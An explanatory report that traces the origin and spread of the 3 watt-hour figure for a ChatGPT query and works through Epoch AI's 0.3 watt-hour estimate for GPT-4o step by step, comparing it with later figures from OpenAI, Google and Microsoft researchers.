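# Epoch AI's estimate that a ChatGPT query uses about 0.3 watt-hours

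## The estimate and the 3 watt-hour figure it revised

Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated that a typical query to OpenAI's ChatGPT used about 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity in early 2025. The commonly cited figure at the time was 3 Wh, ten times as much. You published the estimate in *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, the 7 February 2025 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter.

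The estimate applies to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, and not to any model OpenAI has released since. A query is one user message and the model's response to it. A typical query is a short typed question with a text answer of 500 tokens, or roughly 400 words, and no images, voice or long documents. Epoch AI put the average US household's electricity use at more than 28,000 Wh a day, which is as much as over 90,000 typical queries use.

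Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh figure and the older 3 Wh figure are both calculations made without meter readings from OpenAI's data centers, so the accuracy of each depends on its assumptions.

### The terms of the calculation

A watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A 10-watt bulb uses 10 Wh in an hour. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is a thousand watt-hours, a megawatt-hour (MWh) a million, a gigawatt-hour (GWh) a billion and a terawatt-hour (TWh) a trillion. Manufacturers rate chips in watts, so calculating a query's energy use also requires knowing how long the query occupies the chip.

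Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about 0.75 English words in OpenAI's models. The model first processes the user's input, a stage known as prefill, and then produces its answer one token at a time. Generating each token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) for each of the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. A model with 175 billion parameters therefore needs about 350 billion FLOP per token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count toward the total.

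Running a trained model to answer queries is called inference. Most companies do it on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations in parallel. The two relevant here are Nvidia's A100 and its faster successor, the H100. Operators process many users' queries together on the same chips, which is called batching, because a chip that has fetched the model's parameters from memory can use them for dozens of answers at once. An answer that takes ten seconds to appear can therefore use much less than ten seconds of one chip's time.

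The calculation then accounts for two kinds of utilization. Compute utilization is the share of a chip's maximum computing rate that it achieves in practice. It is low in inference because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Power utilization is the share of its maximum power that the hardware draws on average. A chip that computes at a tenth of its top speed takes ten times as long to process the same query, which multiplies the energy by ten, but if the hardware draws 70% of its maximum power, the energy is 30% lower. The two kinds of utilization do not move together, because a chip that is waiting for memory does little arithmetic but still draws a good deal of power.

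Every energy figure also has a measurement boundary, which defines what it counts. A figure may cover only the chips, or it may also include the servers around them, idle machines, cooling, or training. For instance, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, but that figure, unlike Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh, includes a share of the energy spent on developing the model.

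### Where the 3 watt-hours came from

The 3 watt-hour figure comes from *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023), a four-page commentary published in the energy journal *Joule* in October 2023. Alex de Vries was a PhD candidate in Amsterdam known for his work on the electricity use of cryptocurrencies. He took someone else's estimate of how many servers ChatGPT needed, calculated how much electricity those servers would use in a day, and divided by the number of requests.

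The server estimate came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) modeled the cost of ChatGPT's hardware, not its energy use, to estimate how ChatGPT-style answers would affect Google Search's profits. It estimated that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers holding 28,936 A100 chips, at a cost of $694,444 a day, or 0.36 cents per query.

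| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 13 million | Assumption by Patel and Ahmad |
| Responses per user per day | 15 | Assumption by Patel and Ahmad |
| Responses per day | 195 million | 13 million × 15 |
| Servers, with eight A100s each | 3,617 | Output of the cost model |
| Power per server | 6.5 kW | Full capacity, as given by de Vries |
| Energy per day | 564 MWh | 3,617 × 6.5 kW × 24 hours |
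| Energy per response | 2.9 Wh | 564 MWh ÷ 195 million |

The 6.5 kW per server is about 800 watts per chip, counting each chip's share of the rest of the machine. De Vries assumed that the servers drew this full power around the clock, although Patel and Ahmad had assumed that the hardware was idle half the time. That is presumably why he wrote "at most" 2.9 Wh. His calculation leaves out cooling, which would raise the figure.

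The 195 million daily requests are an assumption, so dividing by them doesn't check the estimate against ChatGPT's real traffic. Patel and Ahmad built their server count up from the cost of each response, so assuming twice as many users would have doubled the number of servers and left the result at 2.9 Wh. The result depends on the chip time per response. With 28,936 chips running all day to produce 195 million responses, each response takes about 12.8 seconds on an A100, which at about 800 watts uses 2.9 Wh.

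The figure therefore depends on the inputs behind those 12.8 seconds. Besides the idle time, the main ones were a model of GPT-3's design with 175 billion parameters, all of them active, a "sequence length of 4k", and an average response of 2,000 tokens. Epoch AI reads the sequence length as 4,000 tokens of input, though the term can also mean input and output combined. The response length is unambiguous. It equals 1,500 words, the length of a short essay. Patel and Ahmad asked readers to challenge their assumptions, and their own firm, SemiAnalysis, published evidence against this one. In a follow-up on search, it counted the tokens in 84 real answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot and found about 350 on average, including tokens that the user never sees. Answers in a search engine are probably shorter than answers in a chat window, but that alone is unlikely to explain a nearly sixfold gap.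 Epoch AI considers the token count the most important reason its own estimate was lower, though it also assumed a newer chip and fewer active parameters.

De Vries compared his 2.9 Wh estimate with other figures, including one measured for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. BLOOM used 914 kWh for 230,768 requests, or 3.96 Wh each. But it was running in a research deployment that had little traffic and, as Epoch AI points out, did not use batching, so the result is weak evidence of how much energy a commercial service with millions of users needs per request.

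De Vries also calculated that a Google search with built-in AI would take 6.9 to 8.9 Wh. The upper figure comes from the same SemiAnalysis model as the 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT request, scaled up to 512,821 servers and 80 GWh a day for all of Google Search. He divided that energy by 9 billion searches a day. Patel and Ahmad had put Google's traffic at about 320,000 searches a second, or 27.6 billion a day, which would give 2.9 Wh per search. The threefold difference between a ChatGPT request and an AI-powered search therefore comes from different estimates of how many searches Google handles.

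### Ten times a Google search

Another derivation in the commentary produced the comparison that the public remembers. In February 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model likely cost ten times more than a standard keyword search. De Vries multiplied 0.3 Wh, the energy that a Google search "reportedly" used, by ten and got approximately 3 Wh.

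Hennessy was talking about money, and the Reuters report, still available as VOA's *Google Grits Over AI Costs*, deals throughout with expenses and margins, such as billions of dollars in extra costs for Alphabet and a fifth of a cent per ordinary search. It attributes the higher price of AI to computing power, above all to expensive chips whose cost a company has to spread over several years, with electricity as an additional cost. A cost ratio can be used as an energy ratio only if electricity makes up the same share of the cost in both cases, and nobody had shown that. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) adds that Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI or with Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing, so he was not speaking from first-hand knowledge of ChatGPT.

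The figure of 0.3 Wh for a search dates from January 2009, when press reports claimed that a typical search used half the energy of boiling a kettle. Urs Hölzle, then Google's senior vice president of operations, responded in a blog post that a search used 0.0003 kWh, or about one kilojoule, including work done beforehand, such as building the search index (Google, 2009). Google had an incentive to report a low number, but it was also the only party with the data.

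That post was fourteen years old when de Vries used it. Search engines matched keywords in 2009 but used language models by 2023. Epoch AI declined to guess how much energy a search uses today, because more efficient chips and data centers could have lowered the figure, while more complex searches and AI-written summaries could have raised it. "Ten times a Google search" therefore compares a 2023 chatbot with a 2009 search engine. Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh estimate happens to match the 2009 search figure, but the two are sixteen years apart, so the match doesn't show that a ChatGPT query and a Google search now use the same amount of energy.

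De Vries noted that his two derivations agreed, at 3 Wh and 2.9 Wh. I would not read much into the agreement, because one figure came from a remark about cost in dollars and the other from a cost model that assumed 1,500-word answers.

 

### How the figure spread

Energy agencies were using the number within months. In its *Electricity 2024* report, the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2024) compared 0.3 Wh for a Google search with 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT request. It calculated that, at 9 billion searches a day, a full switch to AI would require almost 10 TWh of additional electricity a year. This slightly overstates the increase, because 9 billion requests a day at 2.9 Wh would use 9.5 TWh a year in total, about 8.5 TWh more than ordinary searches.

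The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US non-profit energy research organization, repeated the comparison in May 2024. *Powering Intelligence* (2024) lists it among the key messages on its opening page, without a source or de Vries's "at most", but cites de Vries's commentary when the numbers recur later. Journalists picked out the 2.9 Wh figure, although EPRI used it only as an illustration. Its forecasts of data center demand did not depend on the figure, as they rest on assumed growth rates of 3.7% to 15% a year.

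Axios' *AI data center demand poised to juice U.S. power needs* (2024) presented the 2.9 Wh figure as a "stunning stat" from EPRI that same month. In June, The Star's *Power grab* (2024) credited it to recent reports by EPRI and the bank Goldman Sachs. On 1 February 2025, six days before Epoch AI published its revision, AFP's *Generative AI's environmental impact in figures* (2025) stated without hedging that every request to ChatGPT consumes 2.9 Wh, and named the IEA as the source for the comparison with Google. EPRI's reference leads back to one commentary and, through it, to one cost model, but a reader who saw the figure in all these places could easily have taken it for the finding of several institutions.

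To measure how widely the 3 Wh figure had spread, Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles that a Google News search for "ChatGPT energy consumption" returned as of 11 April 2025. Of these, 53% gave the figure or the tenfold comparison, and another 22% gave other precise numbers, probably derived from the same figure. Only 5% explicitly called for caution or more transparency. However, the researchers' account of the figure's origin mentions only Hennessy's remark and Google's blog post. The 2.9 Wh figure that EPRI and the IEA published comes from the server calculation, so discrediting Hennessy's remark does not discredit that figure.

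Writers kept repeating the older figures after Epoch AI's revision. Trindade Pereira (2025), writing for Euronews in March, gave 2.9 Wh, attributed to EPRI, along with the 10 TWh figure. The IEA has since published a lower figure. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (IEA, 2026) estimates that replacing all conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would take less than 4 TWh of electricity a year. Yet Global Footprint Network's *Digging Deeper*, from August 2026, cited de Vries's commentary as a sign that that organization's own estimates of AI electricity use might be roughly ten times too low.

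## How to calculate the 0.3 watt-hours, step by step

The calculation works out how many seconds of chip time a query needs and multiplies them by the power the chip draws, including its share of the server and the building. In one line:

Energy in Wh = (2 × active parameters × output tokens) ÷ (peak FLOP per second × compute utilization) × watts per GPU × power utilization ÷ 3,600

Everything before "watts per GPU" gives a time in seconds. The rest turns that time into joules and then into watt-hours. For GPT-4o in early 2025, Epoch AI used 100 billion active parameters, 500 output tokens, an H100 with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, 10% compute utilization, 1,500 watts per GPU and 70% power utilization. Written out (1e14 is a 1 followed by 14 zeros):

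| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per query | 2 × 100 billion × 500 | 1e14 FLOP |
| Chip time at peak speed | 1e14 ÷ 9.89e14 | about 0.1 seconds |
| Chip time at 10% utilization | 0.1 ÷ 0.10 | about 1 second |
| Average power per GPU | 1,500 W × 0.70 | 1,050 W |
| Energy in joules | 1 second × 1,050 W | about 1,050 J |
| Energy in watt-hours | 1,050 ÷ 3,600 | about 0.3 Wh |

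The appendix to the original post has a misprint. It divides 2e14 instead of 1e14 by the chip's speed, but its result, 0.1 seconds, is correct for 1e14.

### Active parameters: 100 billion

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so the estimate uses a figure that Erdil (2024) inferred from the model's price and speed in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an earlier issue of the same Epoch AI newsletter. Smaller models are cheaper and faster to run. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and delivered 100 to 150 tokens per second to each user. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, cost $30 and ran at 55 tokens per second at most, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil modeled how cheaply and quickly an operator could serve smaller versions of GPT-4, and judged that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters,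 GPT-4o has roughly 200 billion, though he warned that this figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

Epoch AI took the top of that range, 400 billion, and assumed a mixture-of-experts model that uses a quarter of its parameters for each token. The evidence for that design is circumstantial. GPT-4 reportedly has it, as do Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and nearly all the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. A quarter is a fairly cautious assumption. Mixtral, a family of open models from the French company Mistral, uses about 28% of its parameters for each token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses about 5.5% (37 billion out of 671 billion).

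Epoch AI's assumption of 100 billion active parameters is higher than its best guess, but the true number could be higher still. If GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters, the energy would halve if it used a quarter of them and double if it used them all.

### Output tokens: 500

The evidence on answer length comes from *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which describes a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The average response across 243,329 conversations was 269 tokens long. (Epoch AI's main text gives 261, but its appendix gives 269, which matches the published table.) Epoch AI deliberately used a higher figure of 500 tokens.

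The 269-token average may not apply well to ChatGPT in 2025. The conversations date from April 2023 to January 2024, before GPT-4o existed, and people comparing models on a website may ask different things from people who want help with an email. Chiang and colleagues also counted tokens using Meta's Llama 2 tokenizer, which splits text differently from OpenAI's. However, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a similar average, 284 tokens, for the responses that Meta's paid annotators compared, with category averages ranging from 130 for reasoning and tool use to 463 for coding.

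The only data point for GPT-4o itself is higher. Josh You asked the model five questions from his own chat history, and its answers averaged 540 tokens. Five questions are weak evidence, but they give some reason to think 500 isn't a gross exaggeration. The energy is proportional to the length of the answer, so readers who know how long their own answers typically are can scale the result. For example, 1,000 tokens would take about 0.6 Wh.

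The formula leaves out the energy used to process the user's message. The average prompt in Chatbot Arena was 95 tokens. Even if each of those took as much energy as an output token, they would add only about 0.06 Wh (own calculation). The actual amount is lower because the model processes the whole input in parallel, which uses the chip's computing capacity much more fully. For long documents, the input takes too much energy to leave out.

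### Power: 1,500 watts at 70%

An H100 has a power rating of 700 watts, but it also needs processors, memory, fans and networking. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 watts per GPU. Epoch AI added 10 to 20% for data center overhead, mainly cooling and losses in power delivery. This gives 1,400 to 1,530 watts per GPU, and Epoch AI used 1,500.

The 70% comes from measurements in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024). The team, from Microsoft's cloud division, ran several open models on a server with eight A100 GPUs and recorded the GPUs' power draw ten times a second. Power spiked to the chips' rated limit or beyond while a model processed its input, then steadied at a lower level while it wrote its response. From the paper's graphs, Epoch AI put typical power draw at 60 to 80% of the rated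 limit.

The researchers fed the server a constant stream of requests to create a worst case for power, so in that respect 70% is a high assumption. It could be too low for other reasons. The tests used A100 chips and batches of at most 16 requests. Average power rose with batch size, and a busy commercial service probably runs larger batches. Epoch AI also applied a percentage measured on GPUs to the whole 1,500 watts, although the power used by fans and cooling may not fall in proportion to the chips'. If the GPU drew 70% of its 700 watts and everything else ran at full power, the total would be 1,290 watts and the query would use 0.36 Wh (own calculation). That is too high, because Patel and colleagues never saw their server, rated at 6,500 watts, draw more than 5,700.

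They also had data from real inference clusters at a large cloud provider, where power peaked at 79% of what the operator had provisioned. The average must have been lower, so 70% looks reasonable for production too. A later paper, *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), also from Microsoft, centers its power assumption on 70% of 10.2 kW, but it relies partly on the same measurements, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure. Even at 100% power utilization, the result would be only 0.42 Wh.

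### Compute utilization: 10%

This input matters a lot more, and the evidence for it is indirect. Epoch AI calls 10% "a reasonable, though rough assumption".

Waiting for memory keeps utilization low, but this matters less as batches grow, because the chip reads the parameters once for the whole batch and does the arithmetic separately for each user. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a formula for the batch size at which the reading and the arithmetic take equally long. With Erdil's figures for the H100, about 1e15 operations and 3.3 terabytes of memory traffic per second, that batch size is roughly 300 users (own calculation). A batch of 30 would therefore keep the arithmetic units busy at most a tenth of the time.

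Bigger batches slow down everyone's answers. A large model has to be spread over several chips, which must exchange intermediate results for every user at every step, so adding requests to a batch increases the traffic between chips. In Erdil's model, a sensible compromise for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, is a batch of just 58 requests on eight H100s.

#### The argument from prices

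To put a number on utilization, Epoch AI looked at what companies charge to run Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download this model and sell access to it, so competition should keep prices close to costs, and the parameter count is public. The argument goes like this:

1. The model needs 2 × 405 billion FLOP per token, or about 8e17 FLOP per million tokens.
2. An H100 can do up to 2,000 trillion FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that most providers of open models use. That is 7.2e18 FLOP per hour.
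3. An H100 rents for about $2 an hour, so a dollar buys 3.6e18 FLOP at full speed.
4. At full speed, a million tokens would cost about 22 cents.
5. The average price was in fact $3.50 per million output tokens.

The post concludes that providers need about ten times as many GPUs as they would at full speed, which means a utilization of 10%. But $3.50 is about 16 times 22 cents, which implies a utilization of about 6%.

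Putting 6% into the formula would be a mistake, however, because it is a share of the chip's 8-bit peak, and the formula uses the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion, which is half as high. The same prices imply about 13% of the 16-bit peak, which gives 0.23 Wh per query (own calculation). Using 6% with the 16-bit peak would give almost 0.5 Wh, about twice as much. The post's 10% is a round number between the two values, and it makes the formula's result a little too high.

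#### What happens if providers make a profit

The argument treats the whole price as the cost of renting GPUs. If part of the $3.50 is profit or pays for staff and software, the provider spends less than that on GPU time. Each token then takes less GPU time, so utilization is higher and energy use is lower. The zero-profit assumption therefore raises the energy estimate. It would lower the estimate only if providers were selling below cost, which is possible in a young market where companies compete for customers.

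The early and full versions of Erdil's model suggest different margins. Erdil compared the early version with real prices for two smaller Llama models and found that providers seemed to charge less than twice their GPU costs. If the price were exactly twice the cost, utilization for Llama 3.1 405B would be 26% of the 16-bit peak and the GPT-4o query would use 0.11 Wh (own calculation). In his full model, serving Llama 3.1 405B costs $1.31 per million tokens, well under half the $3.50 that providers charged. That assumes an optimal setup with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them, so real costs are probably higher.

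#### A check against benchmarks

Published speed tests allow a check that doesn't involve prices. Parameters and utilization affect the formula's result only by determining how many tokens a chip produces per second. For GPT-4o, Epoch AI's inputs imply about 490 tokens per second per H100, summed over all users. Oviedo and colleagues collected test results for open models on fully loaded H100 servers, and the table uses those for inputs of 500 tokens and outputs of 2,000. The other columns are this report's calculations, using the formula's 1,050 watts per GPU.

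| Model | Active parameters | Tokens per second per H100 | Share of 16-bit peak | Energy for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 256 to 458 | 21 to 37% | 0.32 to 0.57 Wh |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 39 billion | 2,678 | 21% | 0.05 Wh |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 130 | 1% | 1.1 Wh |
| GPT-4o, as assumed by Epoch AI | 100 billion | about 490 | 10% | 0.3 Wh |

In the benchmarks, Llama reaches two to four times the assumed 10% utilization. A real service can't sustain that around the clock because it has quiet hours and its users want fast answers, so 10% seems fair or slightly pessimistic for a model of this kind.

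Epoch AI derived its 10% utilization from Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that uses all of its parameters for every token, and then applied it to a model it assumed to be a mixture of experts. In a mixture of experts, the chips still read nearly all the parameters for a large batch, but each user needs only a few of them, so the arithmetic units are idle more of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a mixture of experts that uses one parameter in 18, reached only 1% of the peak. At that utilization, 100 billion active parameters would mean 3 Wh per query, about the same as the old figure.

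I don't think this invalidates the estimate. Mixtral 8x22B uses one in 3.6 of its parameters, close to the one in four assumed for GPT-4o, and it reached 21% utilization. The DeepSeek test ran on only ten chips. For the closely related DeepSeek-V3, the preferred number in Erdil's model is 54, which implies a utilization of about 4%. But the assumptions about active parameters and utilization are linked, so someone who thinks GPT-4o uses a much smaller fraction of its parameters can't lower the active parameter count and leave utilization at 10%.

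### Changing one input at a time

All the results below are own calculations with the formula, each changing a single input from Epoch AI's values.

| Changed input | New value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.29 Wh |
| Output tokens | 269 | 0.16 Wh |
| Active parameters | 50 billion | 0.15 Wh |
| Active parameters | 400 billion | 1.2 Wh |
| Compute utilization | 5% | 0.59 Wh |
| Compute utilization | 20% | 0.15 Wh |
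| Power utilization | 60% | 0.25 Wh |
| Power utilization | 80% | 0.34 Wh |

In the 400 billion case, GPT-4o has the most parameters in Erdil's range and uses all of them for every token. This is the only single change in the table that raises the result above 1 Wh.

Epoch AI gives a range of roughly 0.1 to 4 Wh, depending on the assumptions about parameters, utilization and answer length. It attaches no probabilities to the range, so this isn't a confidence interval. An estimate near 4 Wh requires more than one unfavorable assumption, such as 400 billion active parameters and 3% utilization. Combining 50 billion active parameters, 269 tokens and 13% utilization would give about 0.06 Wh, slightly below the range (own calculation).

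OpenAI's prices make the top of the range unlikely for an answer of ordinary length. At $10 per million tokens, a 500-token answer sold for half a cent, enough to rent an H100 for nine seconds at $2 an hour. Nine seconds at 1,050 watts is 2.6 Wh (own calculation). For a 500-token answer to use more than that, OpenAI would have had to sell GPT-4o at a loss or pay much less than $2 an hour for its chips. Such a large customer might pay that much less, so 2.6 Wh is only an approximate upper limit.

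### Where the factor of ten comes from

De Vries's 2.9 Wh and Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh are both essentially chip time multiplied by power. The per-token figures are this report's own calculations, in milliwatt-hours (mWh), or thousandths of a watt-hour.

| | De Vries, 2023 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 2,000 | 500 |
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 100 billion |
| Chip | A100 | H100 |
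| Chip time per query | 12.8 seconds | 1.0 second |
| Power per chip | about 810 W | 1,050 W |
| Energy per query | 2.9 Wh | 0.3 Wh |
| Energy per output token | about 1.5 mWh | about 0.6 mWh |

Epoch AI assumed answers a quarter as long as de Vries did, which accounts for a factor of four in the difference between their estimates. Everything else accounts for a factor of about 2.5. Of that, the smaller number of active parameters contributes a factor of 1.75, and most of the rest comes from the newer chip, which does about 1.8 times as many useful operations per second in these calculations. Higher power use partly offsets the chip's greater speed. Epoch AI's power figure per chip is about 30% higher than de Vries's, even though he assumed full power and Epoch AI assumed 70%, because an H100 server draws more than an A100 server and Epoch AI also counted cooling.

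This split is rough. Epoch AI reads the older calculation as also covering 4,000 input tokens per query, while the newer one counts none. Some of the 2.9 Wh therefore went into processing input, and dividing all of it by 2,000 output tokens overstates the energy used per output token. So the better chip and the smaller model may explain less than a factor of 2.5, and the assumptions about how much text people send and receive may explain more than a factor of four.

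## Checking the estimate against later figures

In February 2025, Epoch AI had no measurement from a large commercial chatbot to check its 0.3 Wh estimate against. Four figures for ordinary text queries have appeared since, all between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Only Google's is a documented measurement of a working service.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a figure in one sentence of a blog post on 10 June 2025: "The average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That August, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 0.24 Wh for a text prompt to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft simulated queries to large open models and published a median of 0.31 Wh in *Joule* in 2026. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) estimated 0.42 Wh for a short GPT-4o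 query, based on the speed of the model's answers.

| Source | What the figure describes | Method | Measurement boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | GPT-4o query, 500 output tokens | Calculation | Chips, servers, cooling | 0.3 Wh |
| Altman | "Average" ChatGPT query | Not stated | Not stated | 0.34 Wh |
| Elsworth and colleagues | "Median" Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | Measurement in production | Chips, host processors and memory, idle machines, cooling | 0.24 Wh |
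| Elsworth and colleagues, narrower version | The same, in the most efficient tenth of data centers | Measurement in production | Active chips only | 0.10 Wh |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Open models above 200 billion parameters, median of 300 output tokens | Simulation from benchmark speeds | Chips, servers, cooling | 0.31 Wh (middle half 0.16 to 0.60) |
| Jegham and colleagues | GPT-4o query, 300 output tokens | Inference from answer speed | Chips, servers, cooling | 0.42 Wh |

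### Altman's sentence

Altman runs the company that has the data, which is the main reason to take his figure of 0.34 Wh seriously. But he gave no method, and Oviedo and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether anyone measured the figure or only estimated it. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton says a reader would need to know whether a query is one exchange or a whole conversation, which model answered it and over what period, and whether the figure includes cooling, storage, networking or training.

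Altman's "average" may also not be comparable with Epoch AI's estimate, which is for a typical GPT-4o query. If he meant the mean over all ChatGPT queries, his figure includes models that use less energy and reasoning queries that use much more, and a few of those reasoning queries can account for most of the mean. For instance, if 5% of queries used 4 Wh each, the other 95% would have to average about 0.15 Wh for the overall mean to be 0.34 Wh (own calculation). The match between 0.34 and 0.3 is therefore only weak evidence that Epoch AI's inputs were right. Altman's figure does make it hard to believe that an ordinary query uses 3 Wh, unless he was badly wrong or left out most of the energy.

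### Google's measurement

Elsworth and colleagues had the power readings and prompt counts that outside researchers lack. They identified every model behind the Gemini app, including small ones that classify and route prompts, and the machines that ran them. They measured power at those machines' power supplies, multiplied it by the time each machine was allocated to a model, and added the data center's overhead. Then they divided the total by the number of prompts over a day or longer.

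Google's result for May 2025 was 0.24 Wh per prompt. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of that, and the host machines' processors and memory used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines, which Google keeps ready for traffic spikes and failures, added 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overhead added another 0.02 Wh. The figure excludes training, users' own devices and the external network.

The same team also calculated a figure of 0.10 Wh using the narrower method of most earlier studies. Counting only the active accelerators lowers 0.24 Wh to 0.14 Wh. Taking readings only from the most efficient tenth of data centers, to imitate a fully loaded benchmark, lowers it further to 0.10 Wh. Both 0.24 Wh and 0.10 Wh describe Gemini in the same month, but someone who saw them in separate articles could easily conclude that one chatbot was 2.4 times as efficient as another.

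To find the "median" prompt, which it puts at 0.24 Wh, Google ranked its models by their average energy per prompt, rather than ranking individual prompts, and counted prompts along the ranking until it reached the middle one. The published figure is the average for the model that served that prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model handles 40% of prompts at 0.1 Wh each, a medium one 35% at 0.24 Wh and a large one 25% at 2 Wh. The "median" is then 0.24 Wh, but the mean over all prompts is 0.62 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues chose this measure because a small share of prompts, with long outputs or on poorly used machines, uses a disproportionate amount of energy. The measure is reasonable for describing an ordinary prompt, but multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts does not give Gemini's total energy use.

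Google's measurement can't confirm Epoch AI's inputs, because Gemini is a different model from GPT-4o and Google designs many of its own chips. Oviedo and colleagues note that Google also did not disclose the length of the queries or the mix of models. The measurement does establish that in 2025 a very large service could answer ordinary prompts using a few tenths of a watt-hour each, including idle machines and cooling.

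Google's measured total is about 1.7 times the energy of its active accelerators. Epoch AI's figure of 1,050 watts is 2.1 times the 490 watts it implies for the GPU alone, so Epoch AI allows proportionally more for everything around the chip than Google measured. With Google's ratio, the GPT-4o estimate would fall to about 0.24 Wh (own calculation), which matches Google's own result only by coincidence.

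### Microsoft's simulation

Oviedo and colleagues based their estimate on the benchmark speeds of open models on fully loaded H100 servers, not on readings from a commercial chatbot. They divided a server's power by its tokens per second to get the energy per token, then multiplied that by the length of the answer and by a factor for data center overhead. They repeated this for 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and overhead.

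The 0.31 Wh is the median for three models: DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron Ultra, a 253-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. Half of the simulated queries fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Much of that spread comes from differences in answer length, so it isn't a margin of error for ChatGPT's average. Oviedo and colleagues observe that Altman's, Google's and Epoch AI's figures all lie within this range, but that is weak confirmation because the top of the range is almost four times the bottom.

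The choice of models also affects the result. Llama 3.1 405B alone came out at 0.39 Wh, and the smaller Mixtral 8x22B at 0.06 Wh. The researchers set the threshold at 200 billion parameters so that the group would resemble leading commercial models. Erdil's best guess for GPT-4o is about 200 billion, which puts it at the edge of that group.

The study is less independent of Epoch AI's estimate than it looks. Both use the 70% power assumption, and both take the length of ordinary answers from Chatbot Arena and the likely size of GPT-4o from Erdil. Only the measured speed is new, and it replaces the compute utilization that Epoch AI inferred from prices.

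The 0.31 Wh figure excludes the energy used by idle machines because the benchmarks ran on fully loaded servers. When the researchers calculate totals, they multiply by 1.31 to account for quiet hours, spare servers and networking. Doing the same for a single query gives about 0.41 Wh (own calculation). Epoch AI's estimate already includes some idle time, since its 10% utilization is based on prices that have to cover the cost of idle GPUs.

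### GPT-4o's speed as evidence

Jegham and colleagues are the only ones besides Epoch AI to estimate GPT-4o specifically. They used public speed tests of its API, the interface through which software developers buy access to the model. According to their formula, a query with 100 input and 300 output tokens took just over two seconds. They assumed that the model ran on a server with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, which together with cooling drew about 5.9 kW, and that the server processed eight queries at once. Each query then accounts for an eighth of the power, about 730 watts, for two seconds, and that makes 0.42 Wh. (The intermediate values are own calculations from their inputs.)

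Jegham and colleagues observed the speed but guessed the batch size of eight, and the result depends heavily on the batch size. When they tested this, going from a batch of four to eight cut the energy by about 45%, and going from eight to sixteen cut it by another 43%. The same query would therefore use about 0.76 Wh in a batch of four and 0.24 Wh in a batch of sixteen (own calculation). They argue that providers keep batches below sixteen so that answers start quickly. But in Erdil's model, a sensible batch size for Llama 3.1 405B is 58, and a batch that large would make the GPT-4o figure far lower.

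Another comparison also suggests that the method overestimates energy use. It gives 1.99 Wh for a short query to Llama 3.1 405B. According to Oviedo and colleagues, ML.ENERGY, a benchmark project at the University of Michigan, measured 0.21 Wh for the same model with slightly longer answers. That measurement covers only the GPUs, but even multiplied by Google's factor of 1.7, it is 0.36 Wh.

Jegham and colleagues also estimate 0.42 Wh for GPT-4o mini, the same as for the larger GPT-4o, because they concluded from its slow answers that it ran on older A100 chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI charged less than a tenth as much for GPT-4o mini. Prices don't track energy use exactly, but the two models seem unlikely to use the same amount of energy with a price gap that large.

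### Why some measurements are ten times higher

BLOOM's 4 Wh per request, which de Vries cited, is about 10 to 17 times as high as the four figures above. Epoch AI reports that the system, which did not batch requests, handled only 558 an hour, or roughly one every six seconds. It drew an average of about 2.1 kW over the 18-day test (own calculation), and that energy was divided among few requests. Ten times as many requests would have raised the power somewhat, but the energy per request would have fallen a long way toward 0.4 Wh.

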